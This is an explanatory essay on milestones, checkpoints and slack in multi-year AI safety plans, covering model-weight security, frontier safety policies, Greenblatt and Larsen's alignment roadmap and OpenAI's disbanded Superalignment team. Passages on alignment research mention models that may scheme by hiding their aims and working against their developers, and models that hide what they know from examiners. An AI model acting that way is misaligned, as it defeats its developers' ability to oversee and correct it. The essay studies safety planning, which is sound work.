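# Interim milestones and checkpoints in multi-year AI safety plans

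## What milestones and checkpoints are for

In AI safety, a roadmap is a multi-year plan that states which safety results an organisation aims to reach and roughly when. Some frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, publish roadmaps for their own security and testing. Governments also write dated plans, such as the EU's AI Act, which has staggered deadlines. Because the promised results may be years away, managers and outside readers usually use milestones and checkpoints to judge in the meantime whether they will be delivered.

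### A plan and its parts

A company might aim to protect its model weights against state-backed thieves within three years. Weights are the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without restrictions or monitoring, for little more than the cost of the computing.

The usual scale for such protection comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND. It grades systems by the attackers they could probably stop: amateurs at SL1, most opportunistic professionals at SL2, and criminal syndicates and disgruntled insiders at SL3. An SL4 system could stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations, and an SL5 system could plausibly stop most of the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

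Developers do not publish where they stand on this scale. The security researcher Lisa Thiergart guessed in an undated talk, *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. The company in this example therefore starts at about SL3 in January 2027 and aims for SL5 by December 2029. That goal is its end target, which means the final result the roadmap is meant to deliver, together with its date or condition.

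A milestone is an intermediate result, stated in advance, that is due by a date or before some condition arises. For example, a company might promise a finished design for a shielded data centre by September 2027. A checkpoint, or review point, is an occasion when people compare the evidence with the plan and decide what to do. (Machine-learning engineers also call a saved copy of a model a checkpoint.) In the data centre example, the checkpoint is a meeting where the board reviews the design and the builders' estimates, then approves construction, moves the date or changes the plan. If the company schedules no such meeting, the design can slip by half a year without anyone having to decide how to respond.

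Some checkpoints have no set date. A capability trigger is a measured level of AI ability that sets off a review or a required safeguard. For example, a company could require its board to meet within a week of any test showing that a model can do the work of the company's research staff, whether that happens in 2027 or 2031.

Lead time is the shortest time in which an organisation can finish a piece of work, however much money or staff it adds. Because of lead time, a target for 2029 creates deadlines in 2027. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force, concentrates on the requirements that take years: secure buildings, hardware, and an organisation able to vet and monitor its own staff. Builders should install shielding against stray radio signals during construction. Security features in AI chips take years to develop, and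 a buyer has to approach the chip maker before it settles the architecture, because the buyer can't influence the design afterwards. The task force wants developers to be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if the parts with long lead times are already in place.

RAND advised that a company should normally finish one level before spending heavily on the next. But it said a company that has to move up several levels in a few years may need to identify the slow measures in the upper levels and start on them immediately, alongside the easier ones.

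### Safety policies and roadmaps

A frontier safety policy is a company's protocol for judging whether its models have become dangerous and deciding what protection they then need. METR, a research organisation that introduced the idea in 2023, counted twelve companies with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, eleven covered the security of model weights, and all twelve covered safeguards on models in use. Most began as voluntary documents, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework.

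Google DeepMind's policy, as METR summarised it, pairs model capabilities with recommended security levels, on a scale in line with RAND's. The company recommends level 2 for a model that gives weak or moderately resourced groups a certain amount of help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It recommends level 3 for a model that speeds up machine-learning research to a set degree, and level 4 for one that automates such research, though it says the whole field would have to adopt level 4. These pairings have no dates. A company uses a roadmap to state when it will build the safeguards that its policy calls for at each capability.

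A company needs both a policy and a roadmap because the required security takes a long time to build. Suppose the company in the example had only a policy, which required any model able to automate research to sit behind SL5 security. If a model gained that ability in mid-2028, the company couldn't comply because the building wouldn't exist yet. With only a roadmap, the company would have a date for the building but nothing to stop it from training the dangerous model first.

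Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has both milestones and checkpoints. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a table that pairs capability thresholds with safeguards, and a promise to maintain a separate roadmap, whose goals the company describes as public goals and not hard commitments. The policy also provides for a scheduled checkpoint, a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, the company has to discuss changes to the roadmap and any goals it missed. The chief executive and a designated officer then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what follows for the company's models.

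### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Milestones can measure inputs, outputs or outcomes. An input is something the organisation puts in, such as money, staff or computing power. An output is something it produces, such as a report or a tool. An outcome is a change in the world that the output is meant to bring about.

The distinction is standard in public administration. *The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993* requires US agencies' performance plans to contain clearly defined milestones and a balanced set of indicators, including output and outcome indicators where appropriate. The OECD's 2002 glossary defined outcomes as the likely or achieved short- and medium-term effects of an intervention's outputs, and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2003) reprinted the definition in its bilingual edition, *評価関連用語* ("evaluation terms"). The glossary began in development aid, but the second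 edition, *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development*, is meant to serve any field of public policy.

For the company with the weights, a roadmap might run as follows (the entries are invented).

| Due | Milestone | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | The company hires 40 security engineers and sets aside the building budget | Input |
| September 2027 | Architects finish the design of a shielded data centre | Output |
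| June 2028 | Engineers run a real training job on a prototype network with no outside connection | Output |
| March 2029 | Hired attackers, some with staff passes, spend three months trying to copy the weights and fail | Outcome |
| December 2029 | The weights have SL5 protection | End target |

Input milestones are available from the first month, and anyone with access to the accounts can check them. They show that the company has started and has diverted resources to the work, but not whether the spending is improving security. Anthropic notes, about AI research in general, that doubling the inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress, and there is no reason to expect better returns from security engineering. Still, a company controls inputs more fully than any other part of a plan, so they are reasonable things to promise. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, of the research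 organisation GovAI, proposed in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals, as a fairly easy way to become more accountable.

Disputes about output milestones are usually short, because people only have to check whether the output exists. But its existence doesn't show that it works. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) has included both output goals, such as an internal report on data retention, and an outcome goal for an attack-finding system that had to beat the company's public bug bounties.

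RAND's scale illustrates the gap between outputs and outcomes. RAND defines each level by an outcome, which attackers the system can stop, and then lists the measures experts consider the minimum for reaching it. Those measures are outputs, and RAND warns that the lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. It counted 38 routes to a model's weights in nine categories, and strong defences against one category do not make up for weak defences against another. A company could put every SL5 measure in place around its main data centre and still lose the weights through a forgotten copy on a less secure server.

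An outcome milestone comes closest to what the company wants, but a failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. If the hired attackers get the weights out, the system is not secure, whereas if they fail, the company has learned only that these people could not do it with the time and tools they had. No company can hire a test team that matches the adversary Thiergart and colleagues have in mind, which is comparable to 1,000 experts whose knowledge is years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with up to $1 billion.

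The absence of any known theft is even weaker evidence. RAND reports that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of its national-security interviewees said that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public. Its experts also disagreed about what the top security levels require, with some thinking the SL3 measures would be enough against anybody and others thinking no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Even a clean test result near SL5 will therefore need a good deal of supporting argument.

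Outcomes also come late. The company can't test how well the building withstands an attack until it is built, so for the first half of the roadmap it has to rely mostly on inputs and outputs. It can get some evidence about outcomes sooner by testing parts early, for instance by having a small team attack the prototype network in 2028, before the site is finished.

### The four jobs of a milestone, and where they conflict

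An interim milestone can force work to start, show whether the plan is on track, let outsiders judge progress, and give the organisation a chance to change course while it still can.

The best first-hand account of forcing is *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) by Holden Karnofsky, who led that year's rewrite of Anthropic's policy. It describes the company's effort to make its models resist jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) on requests about chemical and biological weapons. Engineers had to build filters into production systems and keep their running costs low. Other staff had to rule on customers' requests for exemptions and check that partner companies ran the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities, and some had their own views on what was dangerous. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have got as far without a publicly declared goal. He calls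 this a forcing function, meaning a public or binding goal that makes an organisation give resources to work it would otherwise put off. The mechanism is plausible, but Karnofsky helped to shape the policy, and we can't observe how Anthropic would have done without it. He also reports that forcing failed for the next security standard, which people inside the company took to mean protection against state-backed attackers. That goal was "daunting and abstract", and the urgency went away. He concludes that goals should be ambitious but achievable.

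One good reason to set milestones is that they turn a distant, ambitious goal such as "SL5 by December 2029" into tasks a team can act on, such as "a finished design by September".

To reveal whether the plan is on course, a milestone must also be hard enough that a failing plan would probably miss it. Suppose a sound plan would meet an easy milestone 95% of the time and a failing plan 90% of the time. An observer who started at even odds that the plan was sound should move only to about 51% when the company meets the milestone. If a sound plan would meet a harder milestone 80% of the time and a failing plan 20%, the observer should move to 80%. Missing an easy milestone is informative (the estimate here falls to one in three), but a company that sets easy milestones will rarely miss one. Karnofsky's advice to keep goals achievable is sound for getting people to work, but followed too far,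 it leads to milestones that a company would probably meet whether or not the weights were ever going to be safe.

This problem is worse for outsiders, who often see little except which milestones are marked complete. Williams and Freund credit Anthropic's roadmap with concrete near-term goals that make it easier to assess how realistic the company's plans are and how much progress it has made. They also point out that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Some redaction is hard to avoid, because a detailed public schedule of security work would also show thieves which protections are still missing.

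A board's options for changing course depend on when the checkpoint falls. If it learns in 2027 that its chip supplier will not add the security features it needs, it can press the supplier, look for another one or redesign the system to work without those features. If it doesn't find out until the autumn of 2029, it can only move the date or lower the target.

Being free to change a goal weakens it, because staff who expect a deadline to move will take it less seriously. As a compromise, Anthropic allows its roadmap to change but commits to "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious simply because it could not meet them. How much this commitment restrains the company depends on who judges why a goal was changed, and the company currently makes that judgment itself.

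When a checkpoint carries heavier consequences, outsiders can rely less on a favorable result because the company has more to lose from an unfavorable one. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, a finding that a model had crossed certain capability thresholds could have required the company to pause or slow its work. Karnofsky writes that he felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked those capabilities, although he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls.

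Even a modest deadline can weaken the evidence a checkpoint is meant to collect, because a hurried test can miss a dangerous ability. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of model evaluations three days after the three-month interval in its policy had ended. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of policy changes that the extra days let staff draw out the models' abilities more fully, and that the company lengthened the interval to six months so that nobody would have to rush. That reasoning is fair, but the change also halved the number of scheduled tests per year, in a field where a lot can happen in six months.

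A single milestone doesn't have to serve all four purposes. The company guarding its weights could use the March 2027 hiring target to spur people to act, and accept that meeting it will prove very little. The June 2028 prototype network could then be hard enough that the company could realistically fail. Outside testers would report the result, and the board would already have a meeting scheduled for the following week.

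## How a back-loaded target becomes unachievable

A company can lose a safety target long before the target falls due. Managers can see this coming if they track slack, which is the time left until the deadline minus the time the remaining work needs at the fastest possible pace:

slack = time left − (remaining work ÷ fastest pace)

While slack is positive, the organisation can fall somewhat behind and still meet the target. At zero, it has to work at full capacity until the deadline. Below zero, it can't meet the target, even if the deadline is years away. The danger is greatest with a back-loaded target, meaning one whose plan leaves most of the work or difficulty to the last part of the period.

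### Meeting every yearly goal and still failing

Suppose a safety project requires 100 units of work and is due in four years. The team can do at most 40 units a year. Its managers plan 10 units for the first year, 10 for the second, 30 for the third and 50 for the fourth. The team meets the plan exactly for the first three years.

| Point in time | Work remaining | Time left | Time needed at full pace | Slack |
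|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 units | 4 years | 2.5 years | 1.5 years |
| End of year one | 90 units | 3 years | 2.25 years | 0.75 years |
| End of year two | 80 units | 2 years | 2 years | 0 |
| End of year three | 50 units | 1 year | 1.25 years | −0.25 years |

At the end of year two the team can still finish, but only by doing 40 units in each of the two years left. The plan asks for 30. The team does 30, reports its third success in a row, and now has 50 units to do in a year that has room for 40. It has lost the target a year early although it met every yearly goal. (Strictly speaking, it lost the target in the first days of year three, as soon as it fell short of full pace.)

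In practice, nobody knows the team's limit exactly enough to see on the first day that 50 units will not fit into year four. A back-loaded plan also gives the team little chance to discover that limit, because people work at a quarter of full pace for the first two years. If the true maximum were 35 units a year, the plan would run out of slack a little over seven months into year two, after the team had done 16 units without missing a target.

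Each year uses up slack, measured in years, equal to one minus the ratio of the team's actual pace to its fastest pace. A year at 10 units uses up nine months of slack, a year at 30 uses up three months, and a year at the fastest pace of 40 uses up none. The team therefore can't regain slack by working hard later. Slack increases only if somebody extends the deadline, cuts the remaining work or raises the fastest pace.

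Checkpoints have to come before the slack runs out, because speeding up takes time. If the team needs six months to recruit people and get from 10 units a year to 40, the last useful checkpoint falls in the middle of year two. A board that looks only at the share of yearly goals completed will see 100% at that checkpoint and have no reason to act. Climate targets can be back-loaded in the same way, as Germany's constitutional court found in 2021.

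The formula treats work as something a team can divide up and do in any order, but in much of it one step has to finish before the next can begin. Such work takes at least as long as its longest chain of steps, and extra staff will not shorten that chain. For example, suppose the company that aims to protect its model weights to SL5, the highest level on RAND's scale, by the end of December 2029 needs at least 15 months to build its shielded data centre, three for the attack test, and six for repairs and a second test. These steps add up to at least 24 months, so construction has to start by the beginning of January 2028, and a design due at the end of September 2027 leaves at most three months of slack. If the architects deliver the design six months late, the company can no longer meet its target, even though the deadline is still 21 months away.

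### When nobody knows the deadline

For many safety measures, the real deadline is the arrival of a dangerous capability, which nobody can date in advance, rather than the fixed date assumed so far. Suppose, in the four-year example, that the chances of the capability arriving at the end of years one, two, three and four are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% respectively.

The back-loaded plan will have produced 10, 20, 50 and 100 units by those four points. Its expected completion on arrival is 0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.4 × 100, or 60 units. This is generous because it assumes the team can do 50 units in the last year. If the limit of 40 holds, expected completion drops to 56 units and the team never finishes in time.

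| Plan, in units per year | Expected completion on arrival | Chance that all the work is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Back-loaded (10, 10, 30, 50) | 60 units | 40% |
| Even (25, 25, 25, 25) | 75 units | 40% |
| Full pace from the start (40, 40, 20) | 90 units | 70% |

An evenly spaced plan looks better than a back-loaded one if every unit of work gives some protection. But if the work protects only when complete, the two plans are equally good, because both finish at the end of year four and fail if the capability arrives sooner. In that case, only the plan that finishes a year earlier improves the odds.

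Some safety work is useful even when it is only partly done. A company that has tested its model for half of the known kinds of misuse knows more than one that has tested for none. Security is often closer to all-or-nothing, because an attacker will look for the server that was left unprotected.

Managers can sometimes change which case they are in by dividing the 100 units into two packages of 50, the first of which protects against something by itself. The even plan completes that package by the end of year two and has it ready in 90% of cases. The back-loaded plan completes it a year later and has it ready in 70%. RAND's advice to finish one security level before spending heavily on the next has this advantage, since a complete SL3 system keeps out criminal gangs, while a half-built SL5 system might not keep out any particular group.

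Working at full pace from the start costs more in the early years and takes people away from other projects. It also means doing most of the work when the team knows least, which is the starting point of the argument for waiting.

### The argument for leaving work until later

Back-loading can be a deliberate choice. The argument for it has three premises:

1. Later researchers will know more, so they will waste less effort on the wrong problems.
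2. They will be able to study systems closer to the dangerous ones.
3. They will have AI to do much of the research.

If all this is true, an hour of safety work will achieve more later than it does now, so an organisation with limited hours should save most of them. In the formula, the first two premises imply that the remaining work will shrink, and the third implies that the fastest pace will rise. Either change could let the four-year project finish on time. With 50 units left and a year to go, the team needs to work only 25% faster than its old maximum. If AI tripled that maximum to 120 units a year, the team could do nothing for three years and still finish two months early.

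The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued for the first premise in a 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He described a problem he called nearsightedness, where someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learn that a different part of AI mattered more, that regulation was the better approach, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

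Ord still thought people should start before the danger came closer, because some kinds of effort are worth more when they come early. These include setting the right course, acquiring skills, and growth, by which he meant work that increases the labour available later. An early hour spent recruiting others to a cause, for example, might produce a hundred later hours. He also listed serial depth, the need to finish one stage before starting the next, as builders do with the floors of a skyscraper. He therefore advised spending the next decade mostly on general resources and direction, and leaving most direct work on particular risks until afterwards.

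Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen rely on the second and third premises in their alignment roadmap, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* (2026). (Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims that people intend.) The main document, by a non-profit group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, recommends an international deal to delay superintelligence until 2040. The roadmap, which Greenblatt and Larsen call a very rough draft, covers a harder case called Plan C. There, a responsible company leads its competitors by between one and twelve months and can slow down only for as long as the lead lasts. They divide its path into four phases:

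- **Preparation** has already begun. It lasts until AI roughly triples the productivity of people doing AI research and development.
- **Mitigation and elicitation** follows. The company gets as much useful safety research as it can out of its models, while guarding against models that may be scheming, which means hiding their aims and working against their developers.
- **The pause** starts, by default, when the models are capable enough to take over both AI research and ongoing safety work, if people could trust them. The company stops raising their general abilities and spends most of its lead on making them trustworthy.
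- **Post-handoff** begins when the company lets the AIs manage the further development of AI.

Greenblatt and Larsen favour slowing late because the company's lead is short and can be used only once. A month's pause produces more safety research when the AIs doing the research are more capable, and researchers can also study more powerful systems. They estimate that safety research will run about three times as fast as now, on average, while AI goes from tripling AI research labour to multiplying it fifteenfold, so a month's pause in that period would be worth about three months now.

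This is an argument for slowing the growth of capabilities late, but it gives a company no reason to delay its safety preparation. Greenblatt and Larsen expect building test environments and evaluations to be a large part of the difficulty, possibly most of it, and a company can start on many of those now. They also admit that its researchers might not be able to test and improve their methods fast enough, and might not notice this before time runs out.

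OpenAI's Superalignment team began with a similar hope for AI-run research in 2023. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith considers automating the field very important and thinks it has a real chance of success, but sees many ways it could fail. How much a planner should rely on automation depends partly on lead times, whether anyone can check the results, and when dangerous AI arrives.

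### Lead times

New knowledge is useful only if it comes before the decisions it would improve. In 2029, a company may well know exactly which security features it wants in its AI chips, but the chip maker will already have settled the architecture, so the company will have to choose from existing chips.

Ord was less certain about serial depth than about any of his other considerations, and noted that examples from business seemed to involve a couple of years at most. He was writing in 2014 and using a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, so two years was a small part of the more than 25 years left on that estimate. On a four-year roadmap, a two-year chain of steps takes up half the time.

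Nearsightedness also matters less over a short period. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), Ord points out that neither large language models nor the transformer architecture behind them existed nine years earlier. A researcher in 2014 who waited for them avoided a good deal of guesswork. But if transformative AI came in 2028, he would expect many broad features of the world to look much as they do now. A company with a three-year plan will therefore learn less by waiting than Ord's researcher would have in 2014, and waiting will use up a larger share of its slack.

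The second premise is also difficult because the systems most like the dangerous ones appear only shortly before them. Greenblatt and Larsen's company has a year's lead at most, and work on any safeguard that takes longer than the time remaining has to start before researchers can examine the systems it is for. AI labour will not help much with some of these safeguards. It may produce a building's drawings in an afternoon, but it does far less to speed up pouring concrete, fabricating chips or running a three-month attack test.

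Slow work can still be worth doing even if transformative AI might arrive before it has an effect. Ord once thought there was no time to write another book about the risks, since a book needs about five years to have an effect. He now thinks this was a mistake. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book would probably be in time.

### Checking research done by AI

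AI can already do some alignment research better than people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents worked on known faults in models, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Their best methods outperformed the ideas of 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years of experience in AI safety and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the agents could improve their methods against the benchmarks while each person submitted a single idea. Still, if AI can find good fixes when an organisation needs them, the organisation would have a weak case for assigning scarce staff to such faults years in advance.

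These tasks are suitable because they all have public benchmarks, so people can check whether a fix works without relying on an expert's opinion. Nobody has a comparable benchmark for testing whether a model more capable than its examiners is hiding what it knows.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how AI-run research could lead people to believe that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if none of the AIs is trying to sabotage anything. The concern is a misleading safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Research agents share weights, training methods and data, their studies share assumptions, and the people who review the studies share biases, so the studies can all contain the same error. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of missing a flaw. If their errors are independent,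 the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. If they all have the same blind spot, the chance is still 30%, even though the safety case cites ten studies.

Human research also has shared errors, according to the same paper. Doing the work early and by hand doesn't remove them, but it gives people more time to find them. AI would also produce far more studies than any human team, which would make links between the studies' errors harder to spot.

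Human checking also limits the pace. If checking takes a fifth of a project's time and AI can speed up only the rest, the project can never run more than five times as fast. Greenblatt and Larsen expect that, past a certain level, smarter AI would not speed up research, because the AIs would have to wait for people to understand their work.

Faster safety research doesn't guarantee more slack, because the AI that speeds it up can also bring the deadline closer. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argued that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research. Developers can measure capabilities progress by fairly objective results such as revenue, and can try again after a failure, whereas they have to judge alignment by fallible human opinion. In one of the roadmap's estimates, the speed-up in safety research equals the speed-up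 in AI research raised to the power of 0.6, so if AI research became fifteen times faster, safety research would become roughly five times faster.

A plan can lose all its slack when AI speeds up capabilities research much more than safety research. Suppose a dangerous system is 24 months of AI research away and the safety work would take 12 months, which leaves 12 months of slack. If AI research then runs fifteen times as fast and safety research five times as fast, the dangerous system is 1.6 months away but the safety work needs 2.4 months. These figures exaggerate the effect, because a fifteenfold gain in research labour would not bring fifteenfold progress while computing power stayed scarce, but the slack would still shrink.

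This is why Greenblatt and Larsen's plan needs the pause. A company that stops raising capabilities keeps its deadline from getting closer while the safety work catches up. In the example, it would need to pause for only about a month, well within most of the leads Greenblatt and Larsen consider. But someone has to order the pause when the company has the most to lose by stopping, and they expect companies to push past the thresholds too quickly. A planner who leaves safety research for that period is relying on a future chief executive to order the pause, as well as on future AI.

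Even a pause that starts on time may not last. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes this objection to the AI Futures Project's international deal, which would halt software progress from about 2030 but let computing power keep growing. Total computing power would rise about a hundredfold by 2033 and a further hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then broke down, AI could improve much faster than it would have in 2030, and anyone who had counted on the remaining years of the pause would lose them at once. Far less computing power would accumulate during a single company's pause of a few months.

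### Early arrival

Forecasts of the date are extremely wide. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned, with an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster with the AI Futures Project, instead forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of it happening by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord told Robert Wiblin in August 2026 that he couldn't rule out arrival within the next nine months.

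Planners who pick the most likely year and work towards it can therefore be unready most of the time. In the four-year example, the most likely arrival time is the end of year four, and a plan that finishes then is ready in only 40% of cases. Waiting for better forecasts doesn't solve the problem either. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events arrive, when only the crudest responses will still be possible.

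Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, showed why this kind of uncertainty favours early work. When nobody knows even roughly how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it tends to rise with the logarithm of total effort, so each doubling of effort raises the chance by about the same amount. An extra researcher-year therefore raises the chance about ten times as much after 10 researcher-years of work as after 100. If AI comes early, fewer people will have had time to work on safety, so each contribution will have made a larger difference to the chance of success.

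He compared work aimed at human-level AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at its arrival in the five decades after that. His first model estimates their relative value by multiplying three ratios: how likely each case is, how relevant today's work is to it, and how much total work the other case will receive by comparison. Using median guesses from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he got 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3. The researchers thought early arrival was much less likely, but work aimed at it still came out about three times as valuable.

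A second model, in which work today attracts more work later, favoured the later case by about 1.5 to 1. Multiplying the lowest guesses in the first model gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. The figure of 3.3 is therefore weak evidence. The reasoning behind it is stronger, and Ord added a note to his essay accepting it as a major reason to do direct work earlier.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of what is lost by waiting in the four-year example. Suppose the team follows the back-loaded plan and can add one extra unit of work. If it adds the unit in year one, the unit helps whenever the capability arrives, and its value is proportional to 0.1/10 + 0.2/20 + 0.3/50 + 0.4/100, or 0.03. If it adds the unit in year four, the unit helps in only 40% of cases, on top of 100 others, and its value is 0.4/100, or 0.004. Waiting is worthwhile only if better knowledge and tools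 make an hour in year four more than 7.5 times as productive as an hour in year one. Under the even plan, the threshold is four times. The roadmap's average threefold gain is below both thresholds. Ord's tenfold gain is above both, but he was thinking of decades.

Defenders of late work can reasonably reply that a plan relying on AI to do research does not depend on guessing when dangerous AI will arrive, because AI that can do research will probably appear shortly before it. If the danger comes in year two, the AI that can help will come in year two as well. I think this is right for research that fits into the interval between the two. It does not apply to a data centre that takes two years to build, and it is weak for research whose results people need a long time to check.

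People can also overdo early work. Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to do more to prepare for AI arriving early, but worries that some people who already work on AI safety are betting on it rather than hedging against it. If AI takes until 2035, the field will need researchers, institutions and public trust that people should have been building in the meantime.

### Which tasks can wait

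An organisation can postpone a task if it could still finish in time should the danger arrive early, and if waiting will provide knowledge or a tool that people can name in advance.

To apply this, the organisation first decides how confident it must be of being ready in time. If it requires 90% confidence, its planning date is the last date by which the chance of arrival is at most 10%. It then subtracts the shortest time the task could take, including recruitment, steps that must happen in sequence, and the time people need to check the results. This gives the latest start date. In estimating how long the task will take, the organisation can count on faster AI only for work that people know how to check.

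| Task | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shielded buildings and security features in chips | No | The steps take years, and AI labour shortens few of them |
| Tests that show whether AI-run safety research is sound | No | People need them as soon as they start to rely on that research |
| Fixes for faults that good benchmarks already measure | Usually | AI can do much of the work, and the scores show whether it succeeded |
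| Adjusting safeguards to one future model's weaknesses | Yes, if the basic system exists | Nobody can find those weaknesses before the model exists |
| Research into how a model might hide its aims | Only in part | Methods take time to develop, but the final tests need the model itself |

Under the rule, the four-year project is behind schedule on its first day. To be ready in 90% of cases, the team has to finish by the end of year two, but 100 units of work at 40 a year take two and a half years, so slack is already minus six months. The managers can drop 20 units of work, find a way to do 50 a year, or try to delay the dangerous capability. Otherwise the best they can achieve is to be ready in 70% of cases, which means finishing by the end of year three. That date leaves six months of slack, which the team would use up in eight months if it completed only 10 units a year.

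## Two targets abandoned before they fell due

OpenAI and Anthropic have each abandoned a major safety target before it was due. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team ten months into a four-year plan. Anthropic stopped requiring itself to meet the upper tiers of its safety policy before it had judged that any of its models needed them. Interim milestones might have saved part of OpenAI's plan. In Anthropic's case, they could have shown much sooner that the target was out of reach, but they would not have helped the company meet it.

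### OpenAI's four-year plan

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist at the time, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years, so by July 2027. A footnote added that a solution had to include evidence and arguments that would convince machine-learning and safety researchers. The company admitted that it might not succeed.

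The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a huge scale to solve the rest of the problem. Researchers first needed ways to train it on work that people find hard to judge, and ways to search its behaviour and internals for faults. They would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their methods caught the worst cases.

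This approach needs a lot of computing power but few people. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Leike said the team had about 20 members and would probably not grow beyond a hundred. OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far, to be used over the four years. Leike said the total secured included everything OpenAI had on order.

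The announcement contained no dated milestones, only a plan to share more of the roadmap later. Leike gave some dates when the podcast's host, Daniel Filan, asked where the team ought to be after two years. By mid-2025, Leike wanted techniques that would make the team confident enough to hand work to an automated researcher, with mostly engineering left to do. By mid-2026, he said, the automated researcher should be nearly finished, leaving a year to use it on superintelligence. He accepted that the project would take longer if AI progress was slow, since the problem would then be less urgent. If AI was ready and the alignment research was not, the team would have to tell the public.

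These are reasonable research milestones, although they were one leader's spoken estimates, not company commitments. None covered computing power, which was already short in the first year.

### The computing power that did not come

Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, spoke to six people familiar with the team for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). All six said the team never got anything close to the promised share. Its quarterly computing budgets fell far short of that share, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of the six said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

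*OpenAI #16*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz on the size of the shortfall. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. A researcher added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes the researchers' belief that it kept better hardware for profitable work.

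Most of these sources are anonymous, and the two articles may share some of them. But when Leike left, he wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have published figures that contradict him.

The pledge was so loosely worded that it is hard to say when OpenAI broke it. One of Kahn's sources said the company never told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI would still have owed between 14% and 17% in the final year, and nobody could prove a breach until 2027. The amount the team reportedly received was roughly on that schedule, though the comparison is loose because the New Yorker's figure is a share of the company's computing power at the time, while the pledge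 was a share of what it had secured by July 2023.

The pledge was less generous than it sounded because its base was fixed. If a company's computing power triples every year, 20% of its 2023 supply is less than 1% of its 2026 supply.

OpenAI had one decent reason to provide the computing power late. The plan needed most of it only once it had an automated researcher to run, and Leike said in 2023 that the team still had to work out how to use it well and might need much less. A small allocation in the first year therefore does not prove bad faith. The refused requests are more damaging, since they suggest the team had found uses for more computing power than it was getting.

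### The end of the team and OpenAI's account

In November 2023 Sutskever, as a member of OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team had more trouble getting chips after that, because it had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the team had had this trouble from the start. Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team, which by then had about 25 members.

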